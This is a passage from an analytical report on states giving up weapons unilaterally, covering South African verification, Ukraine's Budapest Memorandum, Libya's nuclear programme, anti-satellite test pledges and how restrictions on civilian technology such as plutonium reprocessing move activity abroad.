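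The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material under the treaty, sent its first team in November 1991. At that point South Africa had declared its nuclear material and facilities but not the bombs it had already dismantled. According to Stumpf, the treaty did not require it to declare them. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995), by the IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, describes how inspectors compared the declaration with operating and accounting records from the time and determined the type and quantity of material that remained. They needed access to closed plants and old archives, and the work took months.

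The records mattered because enrichment only separates uranium and does not create it. The uranium-235 that enters a plant has to end up in the product, in the waste or stuck in the equipment. Ignoring losses, the amount of product *P* from an amount of natural uranium *F* is

*P* = *F* × (*f* − *w*) / (*p* − *w*)

where *f*, *p* and *w* are the shares of uranium-235 in the natural uranium, the product and the waste. If the records show *F* and the waste is still there to measure, inspectors can work out how much bomb material the plant should have made and compare it with the amount declared.

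A small error in the figure for uranium-235 left in the waste can make a large difference to the estimate of a plant's output. Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium from 0.71 to 90 percent uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.30 percent, each tonne of natural uranium yields about 4.6 kilograms of product. If it contains 0.25 percent, the yield is about 5.1 kilograms, or 12 percent more. For a country that admits to six bombs, an error of that size could hide most of the uranium for a seventh. The South African plant was harder to check than this example, because it made uranium at several levels of enrichment and lost a large quantity of gas in an accident in 1979.

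After de Klerk's announcement in 1993, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to its team and began examining the weapons programme itself. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, reports in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that South Africa invited the agency to every site connected with the programme. Accounts still differ on the number of devices. Von Baeckmann and colleagues write that South Africa built seven, while Stumpf says that it planned seven and completed six. Stumpf also says that the dismantling was complete before South Africa joined the treaty, but his own dates show that the last uranium from the bombs reached the Atomic Energy Corporation in early September 1991, almost two months after it joined.

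In 1995 the IAEA announced that it was satisfied that South Africa had accounted for its nuclear material and ended the programme, according to South African History Online's *SA signs Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. The IAEA relied on consistent records and unusually good cooperation, since no measurement could rule out every small hidden stock. The Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* treats South Africa and Iraq as opposite extremes of cooperation, but finds that inspectors in both countries had to assemble a coherent technical picture of the whole programme. Sweden had much less to prove, yet its nuclear inspectorate commissioned Jonter's 2001 history partly to send the IAEA evidence that work abandoned more than thirty years earlier had really stopped.

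## What other states learned from Ukraine and Libya

Nobody attacked Sweden, Switzerland or South Africa after they gave up their nuclear programmes. But Ukraine sent the last of its Soviet warheads to Russia in 1996, and Russia attacked it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya announced at the end of 2003 that it would give up its nuclear programme, and in 2011 Western air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Opponents of disarmament often cite both cases as warnings. However, neither is a clear example of unilateral restraint, because both governments negotiated what they would get in return before they gave up anything important. Neither government could have fired a nuclear weapon when it made its choice.

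### The arsenal Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, nominally the third-largest arsenal in the world. The figure comes from *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on Mariana Budjeryn's history of Ukrainian disarmament, *Inheriting the Bomb*. All the tactical weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992, leaving about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 bombers and hundreds of cruise missiles.

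President Leonid Kravchuk suspended the transfer of the tactical weapons in February 1992, when Ukraine and Russia were quarrelling over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. According to CIA reports that Sinovets cites, he was also angry that Yeltsin had reaffirmed Gorbachev's promises about these weapons without consulting Ukraine. The Ukrainian defence ministry, then under heavy Russian influence, resumed the transfers without the civilian leaders' consent.

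Only the Russian president had the briefcase and codes needed to launch the strategic missiles. Kravchuk asked Ukrainian specialists for a button that would block a launch, but they could not make one. So he shared a spoken code with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine, who was not supposed to obey a launch order from Moscow without it. Kravchuk could therefore block a launch if the general was loyal, but he could not launch the missiles himself.

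Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads. Budjeryn wrote in her book that Moscow controlled the central storage sites, but Pifer, an American diplomat in the negotiations, disputed this. Budjeryn now accepts that the sites passed to Ukraine in 1992. Ukrainian factories had also produced 70 percent of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles. Ukraine therefore had a much better starting point than most governments that have wanted a bomb.

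Estimates of what it would have cost to keep the weapons are vague. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal claims, without giving a source, that an independent launch system would have taken years and billions of dollars. Ukraine would also have had to replace aging warheads, but it could not enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Budjeryn says that Ukraine knew how to build the plants for this but lacked the money, and that it got no further than a feasibility study for an enrichment plant. Viktor Nazarov, a retired general who advised Ukraine's commander-in-chief from 2021 to 2024, told the news agency Ukrinform in November 2026 that keeping the arsenal made sense strategically but not economically, because the state was already struggling to pay for its conventional forces.

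### The Budapest Memorandum

In July 1990 Ukraine's parliament unilaterally committed the republic to having no nuclear weapons. It passed the declaration almost unanimously, with little discussion, and demanded nothing in return. The Chernobyl accident had turned many Ukrainians against everything nuclear, and giving up the weapons looked like a way to leave the Soviet Union. Within a year of independence, however, Ukrainian leaders wanted compensation and protection before giving up the weapons, and the strategic warheads left as part of a trade.

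Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on the terms in January 1994. Russia would pay for the uranium in the warheads with reactor fuel, worth about $500 million according to 24 Kanal, and the United States would pay to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers. Once it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Ukraine would also receive security assurances, which are promises to respect or support a state's security without an obligation to defend it.

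The assurances are in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, formally the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994). In it Russia, Britain and the United States promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows
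- refrain from economic coercion
- seek immediate help for it from the UN Security Council if it suffered an attack, or the threat of one, "in which nuclear weapons are used"
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state
- consult if a question arose about these commitments

None of these promises obliged anyone to fight for Ukraine. The promise to go to the Security Council covered only nuclear aggression, and Russia has a veto there. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use the word for "guarantees" where the English text uses "assurances". In a second article, 24 Kanal explains that American lawyers avoided "guarantees" because it would have implied a duty to use force and required the Senate's approval. The promises are the same in all three languages, so this difference in wording probably affected what Ukrainians expected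 more than what the signatories owed them.

Russia broke the first two promises in 2014, when its forces seized Crimea and instigated fighting in the Donbas region, and again in February 2022, when it launched its full-scale invasion. Putin claimed in March 2014 that a revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Polskie Radio (2025) criticizes the other signatories for doing too little to stop Russia. But they had promised very little, and the weapons and money they have sent since 2022 go well beyond those promises.

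### Would the weapons have deterred Russia?

Yuriy Kostenko led the pro-nuclear group in Ukraine's parliament in the 1990s and argued then that even weapons Ukraine couldn't launch made it safer. His argument has some logic, since a Russian leader could never have been certain that Ukrainian engineers hadn't found a way to use them. In June 2026, Kostenko told the news site LB.ua that the war would not have begun if Ukraine had kept the weapons.

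The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, argues instead that the arsenal could not deter anyone because Moscow controlled the launches. That was true in 1992, but the argument is weaker for 2014. If Ukraine had kept the warheads, its engineers could probably have built their own controls by then.

A better reason to doubt Kostenko is what Ukraine would have faced in the years before it had working control of the weapons. To maintain them, it would have needed either Russian help or expensive new plants, at a time when its economy was shrinking badly. Pifer argues that trying to keep them would also have blocked Ukraine's partnerships with the United States and NATO, large-scale Western aid and cheap international loans. Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before the controls were ready. Budjeryn writes that Ukraine "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear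 weapons", and according to a review in Current (2023), she concludes that disarmament was right for Ukraine as well as for the world.

She also found that there was little fear in Kyiv of a major war with Russia in the early 1990s. The most outspoken supporter of keeping the weapons seemed more interested in deterring the United States than Russia. Pifer thinks Ukraine might well have chosen differently if its leaders had seriously expected an invasion.

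Ukraine would probably have escaped a full-scale invasion in 2022 if it had had a working nuclear arsenal, but it had no working arsenal to keep in 1994. It could either give up weapons it was unable to launch or begin a long, expensive and dangerous attempt to make them usable. Given what its leaders knew, giving them up was reasonable. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet weapons and received the same kind of assurances, and Russia has not invaded Kazakhstan. The assurances failed for Ukraine, which had the worst relations with Russia of the three and needed them most.

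Budjeryn also concludes that Russia's own nuclear weapons helped make the war possible. Fear of escalation kept American troops out of Ukraine from the start. A government looking for evidence that nuclear weapons are useful can therefore find it in Russia's experience without assuming anything about a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

### Libya's programme in 2003

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya’s Nuclear Update* (2004) traces the announcement to secret negotiations with the United States and Britain that had begun in March. That autumn, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. So Libya was trading away a programme that its adversaries had already begun to obstruct.

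The programme was old but not very advanced. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and a plant needs thousands of them connected in groups called cascades. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Libya started work on centrifuges in the early 1980s and had no working machine by 1992. Libyan officials met the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan in 1984 but turned down his offer of centrifuge technology because they thought it too demanding for Libya. Around 1990 Libya bought information from his smuggling network, but no complete machines. It renewed contact in 1995, and in 1997 the network supplied 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Libya got one to work by October 2000. It began three small cascades, the largest with 64 machines, but finished none of them before it moved the equipment in 2002 for security reasons.

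Libya had also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better design. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but the rotating parts, which are the hardest to make, never came. The network also supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had worked on a weapon, and concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture the components.

Uranium was another obstacle. Libya had more than 2,000 tonnes of ore concentrate but no plant to turn it into the gas that centrifuges use, and had imported only about two tonnes of the gas. If the imported gas was made from natural uranium, the enrichment formula used for South Africa gives roughly 6 kilograms of bomb material, less than a quarter of what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb.

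It is very unlikely that Libya could have built a bomb in the eight years to 2011, given that it had produced no enriched uranium in the previous twenty. It would have needed the missing rotors, a conversion plant, several thousand working centrifuges and a weapon design it could build, all while foreign intelligence services watched its supplier. It was not impossible, because the Khan network was selling the parts Libya could not make, but that network was already collapsing in 2003.

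### What Libya got in return

*Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological*, Kile's account for the Swedish institute SIPRI, reports that the remaining sanctions on Libya ended in 2004. The nuclear decision was only part of the reason for Libya's rehabilitation. Gaddafi had also recently agreed to pay damages over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, according to Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over*. For several years Libya got much of what it wanted, namely trade, investment and visits from Western leaders.

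An uprising began in February 2011, and Gaddafi's forces tried to crush it. In March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain, France and others started bombing. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Britain and the United States had not promised to protect him from his own population, so the intervention breached a promise less directly than Russia's invasion of Ukraine did. Still, two governments that had welcomed his disarmament helped to remove him less than eight years later.

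A finished bomb might have prevented the 2011 military intervention in Libya. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea* (2011) quotes an assessment that planners would have had to assume a nuclear-armed Gaddafi would threaten to use his weapons to stay in power, and that even a bluff would have changed the whole strategy. But what Libya gave up was crates of parts, which would not have had that effect.

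### North Korea's use of the Libyan case

On 22 March 2011, three days after the bombing began, a North Korean foreign ministry official said that Libya's disarmament had turned out to be "a mode of aggression". He said the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with sweet words such as "guarantee of security", according to Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, an article sympathetic to North Korea. Analysts saw the statement as reinforcing North Korea's refusal to end its own programme, according to a news report reproduced by National Review (2011).

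North Korea refused to give up its nuclear programme years before the 2011 intervention in Libya, so the intervention can't have caused that refusal. The Nautilus Institute's *Supporting Online Material*, a list of North Korea's nuclear statements, records that the country was calling for a non-aggression treaty with the United States in October 2002. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, rejected the idea that it should copy Libya, and tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. Even its state news agency did not claim that the intervention had caused these decisions. In early 2013, after a third test, the agency used Libya to defend the earlier choice, saying that the "tragic consequences" for countries that abandoned their programmes proved that North Korea had been "very far-sighted", according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites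 ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

Libya's example may still have made North Korea less willing to give up its nuclear weapons, but the evidence is mixed. In February 2012, four months after Gaddafi died, North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at its main site in return for American food aid. The deal collapsed within weeks over a rocket launch. A suspension is easy to reverse, so North Korea's agreement to one is weak evidence of whether it would ever have traded away the weapons.

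The argument returned in April 2018, while Trump was preparing to meet Kim Jong Un. John Bolton, his national security adviser, said he had the "Libya model" of 2003 and 2004 in mind, meaning a quick handover of the whole programme. A North Korean vice foreign minister called the comparison absurd, because Libya had been at an early stage while North Korea already had weapons. Trump then denied that he was following the Libya model, but he seemed to think the phrase referred to the war of 2011, and he warned that something similar could happen if Kim refused a deal. His vice president, Mike Pence, repeated the warning. These warnings gave North Korea a strong argument against Bolton's model, because they recalled a war that had come after Libya disarmed. North Korea responded with insults, and Trump cancelled the summit, then held it in June.

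North Korean leaders can justify their nuclear weapons without citing Libya. While inspecting nuclear sites in November 2026, Kim described nuclear weapons as an irreversible choice. JawaPos' article *Kim Jong Un* (2026) reports his complaints about American nuclear cooperation with allies but does not mention Libya or Ukraine. *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify ‘irreversible’ nuclear status* (Park, 2026) reports that analysts see an effort to win Russian and Chinese support before pressure to disarm returns.

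### Iran after the strikes

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also mocked Gaddafi in March 2011 for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began new strikes in February 2026. According to the Turkish news report *Nükleer silahları bir bir kontrol etti*, published by Sözcü, Iranian hardliners argue that the war shows the country needs a bomb to prevent further attacks.

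The Khaleej Times opinion article *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026) describes a bill in Tehran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which several lawmakers publicly supported in late October. Iran still officially says it doesn't want a bomb. The columnist expects a Ukrainian peace deal without guarantees to give supporters of withdrawal their strongest example since Libya. It might, but they hardly need a foreign example when Iran itself has just been at war.

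Iran is also a poor match for Ukraine or Libya, because in 2025 it had not disarmed. It had highly enriched uranium but no bomb, which helped make it a target. Its experience supports the hardliners' view that a country without a bomb is vulnerable, but it equally supports the view that trying to get one is dangerous until the work is finished.

### Why promises fail after disarmament

Behind both cases is what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state gives up a source of power now in return for good treatment later, and when the time comes its stronger partner can decide whether to provide it. Let *G* be what the partner would gain by breaking its promise, *L*₁ what it would lose by doing so while the other state is armed, and *L*₂ what it would lose after that state has disarmed. Disarmament itself causes the promise to fail when

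*L*₁ > *G* > *L*₂

If a partner would gain 5 by breaking its promise, and disarmament lowers what it would lose from 8 to 3, the promise stops being safe after the handover, even if the partner made it sincerely. Yeltsin may have meant what he signed in 1994, but the gain, *G*, depends on who governs, and Putin judged it differently twenty years later.

The problem is only as large as the difference between *L*₁ and *L*₂. For Libya the difference was small, because a few unfinished centrifuge cascades would have done an attacker almost no harm. For Ukraine the difference depends on whether the country could have gained control of the nuclear weapons on its territory.

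Both countries received the benefits that were due during or soon after the handover. Russia owed Ukraine reactor fuel while the warheads were still leaving, so Ukraine could have stopped shipping warheads if the fuel had not come. The promises that failed had to hold for many years after the weapons were gone. A commitment from an ally to fight for Ukraine would have raised *L*₂, but no country offered one.

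A state can also protect itself by keeping the ability to resume what it gave up. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment but did not dismantle the program, and after the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran enriched uranium to higher levels than before. Iran therefore had a way to respond to a broken promise, which Ukraine and Libya lacked, but the same uranium later led to the bombing of Iran.

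Ukraine offers the clearest sign that any of this has changed a government's decisions. It has not tried to build a bomb, but it now bargains differently. In October 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had given up everything that guaranteed its security, and he insisted that Congress approve any new American guarantees, according to 24hod.sk's *Nie ďalšie Budapeštianske memorandum. Kyjev žiada bezpečnostné záruky od USA* (2026). American negotiators had offered guarantees resembling NATO's in December 2025, and officials said the guarantees would go to the Senate. The Khaleej Times article reports that in November 2026 Trump declined to discuss them until there was a peace deal, which would again leave Ukraine making its concessions first.

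## Whether states give up only weapons of little value to them

States that have given up weapons unilaterally have mostly given up ones that added little to their security. Ukraine could not launch the warheads it gave up, Libya gave up crates of centrifuge parts, Britain's gas shells were mostly out of date, and Nixon's advisers thought the United States could do without germ weapons. A sceptic could conclude that these cases show nothing about the capabilities states prize. However, some of the cases fit the pattern badly, and the argument easily becomes true by definition if giving up a weapon is taken as proof that it had little value.

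### Judging value before the decision

The argument is that states have unilaterally given up only weapons that added little to what their other forces already provided, so past restraint is no guide to what a state would do with a capability that adds a lot.

If *S*(*F*) is a state's security with all its forces and *S*(*F* − *w*) is its security without weapon *w*, the marginal value of the weapon is

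*m* = *S*(*F*) − *S*(*F* − *w*)

Nobody can calculate this, but officials make the same comparison whenever they ask what they would use instead. A very destructive weapon can still have a low *m*. For example, a country that can already destroy an enemy's cities with missiles gains little from being able to spread disease there too.

The claim that states have given up only weapons of little value is circular if the only evidence of a weapon's low value is that a state gave it up. A fair test has to use what officials wrote, planned and paid for before the decision. It also has to include the views of officials who opposed the decision, because its supporters' views alone would make nearly every abandoned weapon look worthless.

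A weaker version of the claim is that states give up a weapon when they expect to gain more than they lose. That is true of almost any deliberate decision, and it is consistent with a state giving up a valuable weapon for a large enough benefit.

### How the earlier cases compare

The table rates eight steps by what people thought at the time. The ratings are rough, and the one for the Soviet test halt relies on American assessments.

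| Step | Value to the holder | Substitute | Stage of development | Cost as a motive | Public pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British chemical weapons, 1956 | Low for old stocks, unclear for nerve gas | Nuclear programme, American ally | Old shells and a pilot nerve gas plant | Decisive | Little |
| Soviet troops, 1960 | Low to Khrushchev, higher to his generals | Nuclear missiles, still few | Mature | Strong | Little |
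| Swedish bomb, 1968 | High to commanders in 1954, less clear by the 1960s | Presumed American protection | Research only | Strong | Strong |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Low | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Successful trials, small stock | Minor | Strong, but mostly about chemicals |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Low for the moment | Existing warheads | Modernisation slowing | Minor | Little |
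| Soviet tanks and troops, 1988 | High to many generals, lower to Gorbachev | The larger force that remained | Mature | Strong | Unclear |
| South African bombs, 1990 | High in the strategy of 1978, low after the Angola settlement | None | Six finished bombs | Mostly diplomatic | None, because of secrecy |
| American tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Disputed | Precise conventional weapons, bombs kept in Europe | New versions already cancelled | Moderate | Over the budget deficit |

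No state in these cases gave up something that its officials agreed was vital. But only the germ weapons and the old British shells were clearly of low value all along. In most of the other cases, officials disagreed about how valuable the thing was, or its value had fallen shortly before the decision.

The American review of 1969 is the best support for the sceptic, because it covered both chemical and biological weapons. Nixon had the same advisers, rival and critics in both cases. The public was angrier about chemical weapons, yet he kept those and gave up the biological ones. The value his advisers placed on each weapon predicts his choice better than public pressure does.

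### Cases that fit badly

Germ weapons had worked in American trials before Nixon gave them up. That is weaker evidence than it seems against the sceptic's view that states give up only weapons of little value to them, because the National Security Council was asking what germ weapons added when the United States already had weapons that worked better.

The tactical nuclear weapons given up in 1991 are harder to dismiss as having little value, because American officials disagreed about their worth. The American national security strategy of March 1990, which Bidgood and Revill quote, said that for the foreseeable future the country would "need to retain modern nuclear forces in-theater". Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and his staff considered the forward-based weapons essential for extended deterrence, the American promise to protect allies with its nuclear forces. The army sided with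 Cheney when Powell wanted to get rid of nuclear artillery shells, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Still, the Warsaw Pact, whose army the shells were meant to stop, dissolved between the 1990 strategy and Bush's speech. Bush also kept nuclear bombs in Europe, so he did not give up everything Cheney valued. The case shows that a government can give up weapons its own defence secretary wants, but here it did so only after the main reason for having them had gone.

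Soviet armour is the best counterexample. Gorbachev cut the kind of units an attack needs most, and his generals objected, though a sceptic can reply that the cut was partial and left the Warsaw Pact well ahead. These units were much more valuable to an army that planned to advance than to one that planned only to defend. Gorbachev had changed the army's purpose, which lowered the value of its tanks without any change in the tanks or in NATO.

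South Africa scrapped finished nuclear bombs and had nothing to replace them. But their main purpose was to draw in the United States against Cuban forces in Angola, and Cuba had agreed to withdraw before de Klerk decided to scrap the bombs. This supports the sceptic's claim that weapons have little value to states when they decide to give them up, but it also shows that a weapon a state values can become unnecessary in a couple of years.

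### Other explanations

Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps may be more workable once the development or production of a weapon has levelled off. This fits the American refusal to stop testing in 1985, in the middle of a build-up, and the matched cuts of 1991, when both countries had nearly finished modernising. The United States had also dropped its plans for new tactical missiles and nuclear artillery shells before Bush started work on his initiative. The hypothesis therefore helps to explain how a rival responds as well as why a state takes the first step.

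It works less well in other cases. Sweden ended its nuclear weapons programme before it had built a weapon. Bidgood and Revill include the biological weapons that the United States renounced in 1969, citing the small arsenal and doubts about its strategic value, but those doubts are evidence of low value, whatever stage development had reached. India and Pakistan are a more difficult example. Neither has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, despite repeated crises, yet both have rapidly modernised their forces, as Rabia Akhtar points out in the annex to the same study.

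Levelling off and low value also overlap as explanations. A country that has just finished a generation of warheads has less to learn from another test, so further tests are of little value until it wants the next generation. This can explain a pause in testing, but not why South Africa destroyed bombs it had already built.

Money was decisive in Britain and Switzerland, but it explains why governments look for cuts better than it explains which weapons they choose. Bidgood and Revill reach a similar conclusion about Bush, who was under pressure over the deficit. In 1991 the Soviet Union kept strategic bombers despite the possible savings, perhaps because they were valuable or perhaps only because the defence minister was loyal to the air force.

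The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald emphasize norms instead. They argue that deterrence and military usefulness do not fully explain why states have so rarely used chemical weapons and have not used nuclear ones since 1945, and that shared beliefs about which weapons are unacceptable also restrain governments. Their argument is about using weapons rather than giving them up, and a state can refuse to use a weapon for decades while keeping thousands. But it still complicates the low-value thesis. If American officers were uneasy about germ weapons partly because they found them repugnant, then the norm partly explains the low military value assigned to those weapons in the National Security Council's papers.

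Leaders mattered most where officials disagreed. Gorbachev overruled his marshals and Bush overruled some of Cheney's staff, and a different leader could have taken the opposite advice in either case. Nixon's personal views made less difference, because most of his advisers agreed about the germ weapons. This explanation is difficult to test, since we can't know what another general secretary would have done in 1988. Still, it suggests that a weapon's value limits what a leader can choose, and that leaders have more freedom when experts disagree.

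### The weapons that nobody considered giving up

All these comparisons suffer from a selection effect, because they include only weapons that someone was willing to consider giving up. A weapon that no government would think of abandoning never gets a review or a vote, so it never becomes a case of unilateral restraint.

This weakens the sceptic's evidence as well as the optimist's. Suppose states own 100 kinds of weapon, 90 of low value and 10 of high value, and choose ten to give up at random. On average, nine of the ten would be low-value weapons. A long list of low-value weapons that states gave up therefore does not prove that they chose them for their low value. One also has to know how many low-value weapons states kept, and how often they refused to give up high-value ones.

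Some refusals to give up weapons are on record. Nixon kept chemical weapons, the Soviet leadership kept its bombers, and Reagan decided in 1985 not to trade away his missile defence programme even for Soviet cuts. Both superpowers kept large strategic forces through every round of restraint. These refusals support the sceptic's view that states give up only weapons of little value to them, and they are better evidence than the renunciations.

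They are still few. If a state has probability *p* of giving up a prized weapon each time it seriously considers doing so, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual statistical standard, *n* refusals rule out only values of *p* above

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Three refusals in three decisions are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of up to 63 percent that a state will give up the weapon. Ten refusals in ten are consistent with a chance of up to 26 percent. These limits assume that the decisions were independent, but Gorbachev made two of the eight in the table. Bidgood and Revill also warn that their three cases do not necessarily generalise.

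A handful of cases is more useful against a claim that something never happens, because one good counterexample is enough to refute it. The case of Soviet armour comes close to refuting the strict claim that states give up only weapons of little value to them. It is easier to defend the claim that states rarely give up alone what they currently regard as vital, and that nobody has a clear example of one doing so. This leaves open how a government would behave if it came to see a prized capability as a danger to itself.

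### The American pledge on anti-satellite missiles

The thesis can also be tested against a more recent case that played no part in forming it. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from the Earth's surface or an aircraft and destroy a satellite by striking it. It was the first country to do so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), and no treaty prohibited such tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that the State Department called the pledge verifiable by many parties. That is plausible, because a shattered satellite leaves debris that other countries can track.

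The United States gave up very little by pledging not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025) points out that the pledge does not stop the country from developing these weapons, or even from using them in a war. The United States can also keep practising with missile defence interceptors, which use almost the same technology, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres can lift the same payload to a height of about 1,000 kilometres, which is high enough to reach many satellites. Satellites are also easier to hit than warheads because they follow predictable paths. In 2008 the United States destroyed a failing satellite with one of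 its interceptors, the SM-3.

Testing also endangered the testing country's own satellites, because debris threatens everybody's. A Chinese test in 2007 created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. A Russian test in November 2021 added more than 1,800, and the International Space Station had to move to avoid some of them in June 2022. The American armed forces depend heavily on satellites, so they had a strong interest in ending such tests.

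Much of the case that these tests had little value comes from people writing after the pledge. The Federation of American Scientists even infers this from the pledge itself, arguing that the United States would almost certainly not have made the promise if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites. That is probably true, but it isn't independent support for the thesis. A July 2021 memo is better evidence. In it, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told the armed forces to limit long-lived debris, nine months before the pledge and four months before the Russian test that prompted it. The Defense Department then strongly supported the pledge. So by the stricter standard, too, the United States gave up something of little value.

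Canada joined the anti-satellite (ASAT) test ban in May 2022, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea followed by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise. But only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite in a test. The countries that joined gave up something they had never done and most probably never would have, so few if any count as following in the strict sense.

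In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to encourage all countries to refrain from such tests. Russia and China voted against, and India was among nine countries that abstained, SpaceNews (2023) reports. Critics of the resolution argue that a testing ban is too narrow because it omits the development and use of the missiles, as well as space-based weapons. Their criticism is fair, since the US pledge does not limit the American missile defences that worry Russia and China most. The United States had also opposed a Russian and Chinese draft treaty on space weapons without offering an alternative, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. The US pledge mentioned earlier Russian and Chinese tests but no American ones.

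Tong Zhao, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's annex, thinks Moscow and Beijing now resist sensible proposals more when they come from Washington than from a third country. He suggests letting other countries, particularly in the Global South, take the lead. That might make it easier for Russia and China to agree, but it would not settle their complaint about missile defence. The new defence system that Trump ordered in 2025, described in *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026), includes interceptors in orbit, which could also attack satellites.

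There is no good evidence that Russia or China exploited the pledge. Both had working anti-satellite missiles before 2022, and the United States kept its own means of attack, so the pledge gave them no new opportunity. The three countries still have the largest arsenals of anti-satellite weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). A test worth little to the United States may be worth more to a rival that relies less on satellites and so has less to lose from the debris. The United States gave up little, which made the pledge easy to make but gave neither rival much reason to do the same.

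## National limits on civilian technology and displacement abroad

When a government restricts a civilian technology, companies, scientists and users can take the activity abroad or leave it to foreign competitors. A cancelled missile programme doesn't move to another country in this way, because governments own their missiles. A country that slowed frontier AI would face the problem of displacement with its own companies. Earlier restrictions on plutonium reprocessing, embryonic stem cells, virus experiments and ChatGPT provide some evidence. Less activity seems to have moved abroad than critics feared, but partly because the restrictions reduced activity at home less than they appeared to.

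### The displacement rate

Displacement is activity that moves or grows abroad because one country restricted it at home. The displacement rate is the rise abroad divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 units of research and 30 reappear abroad, the rate is 30 percent, so the world total falls by 70. Climate economists call the same ratio carbon leakage.

Only growth that the restriction caused counts as displacement. Let *C* be the cut at home, *A*₁ the activity abroad after the restriction, and *A*₀ what the activity abroad would have been without it. The displacement rate is

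*d* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / *C*

Suppose the cut is 100 units and foreign activity would have grown by 40 units anyway.

| Observed growth abroad | Growth due to the restriction | Displacement rate | Effect on the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 30% | −70 |
| 40 | 0 | 0% | −100 |
| 160 | 120 | 120% | +20 |
| 20 | −20 | −20% | −120 |

Omitting the 40 units would wrongly put the first rate at 70 percent. The restriction backfires in the third row, which could happen if foreign governments rushed to take the lead. The rate in the last row is negative because other countries copied the restriction.

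If an industry was already shrinking at home, the restriction caused only part of its decline. The displacement rate also doesn't account for how dangerous each activity is, so 30 experiments in a careless laboratory abroad could be riskier than 100 in a careful one at home.

### Plutonium reprocessing after 1977

Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel so that reactors can use it as fuel. The plutonium can also be used in bombs, and in 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium it had separated itself. Two years later President Gerald Ford held back commercial reprocessing in the United States. A fact sheet in the Ford Library shows that he put preventing the spread of nuclear weapons ahead of economic interests.

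Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, went further on 7 April 1977, deferring commercial reprocessing indefinitely and calling for "a concerted effort among all nations" to find better answers to the risks of nuclear power. According to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy*, he also had a domestic motive, since opposing reprocessing let him appeal to environmentalists without turning against nuclear power itself.

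Carter meant the deferral as an example for other countries and tried to make it easier to follow. The Press' *America moves to limit nuclear fuel* (1977) reports that he promised to produce more enriched uranium, which would give reactors a reliable fuel supply. He also kept an American embargo on exports of reprocessing equipment.

France, Britain and Japan continued to reprocess used nuclear fuel. France built two large new plants at La Hague, which opened in 1990 and 1994, and foreign customers helped pay for the first. Britain held a public inquiry in 1977, approved a new plant at Windscale the next year and opened it in 1994. Japan started up a smaller plant at Tokai in September 1977, sent used fuel to France and Britain, and began building a much larger plant at Rokkasho in 1993.

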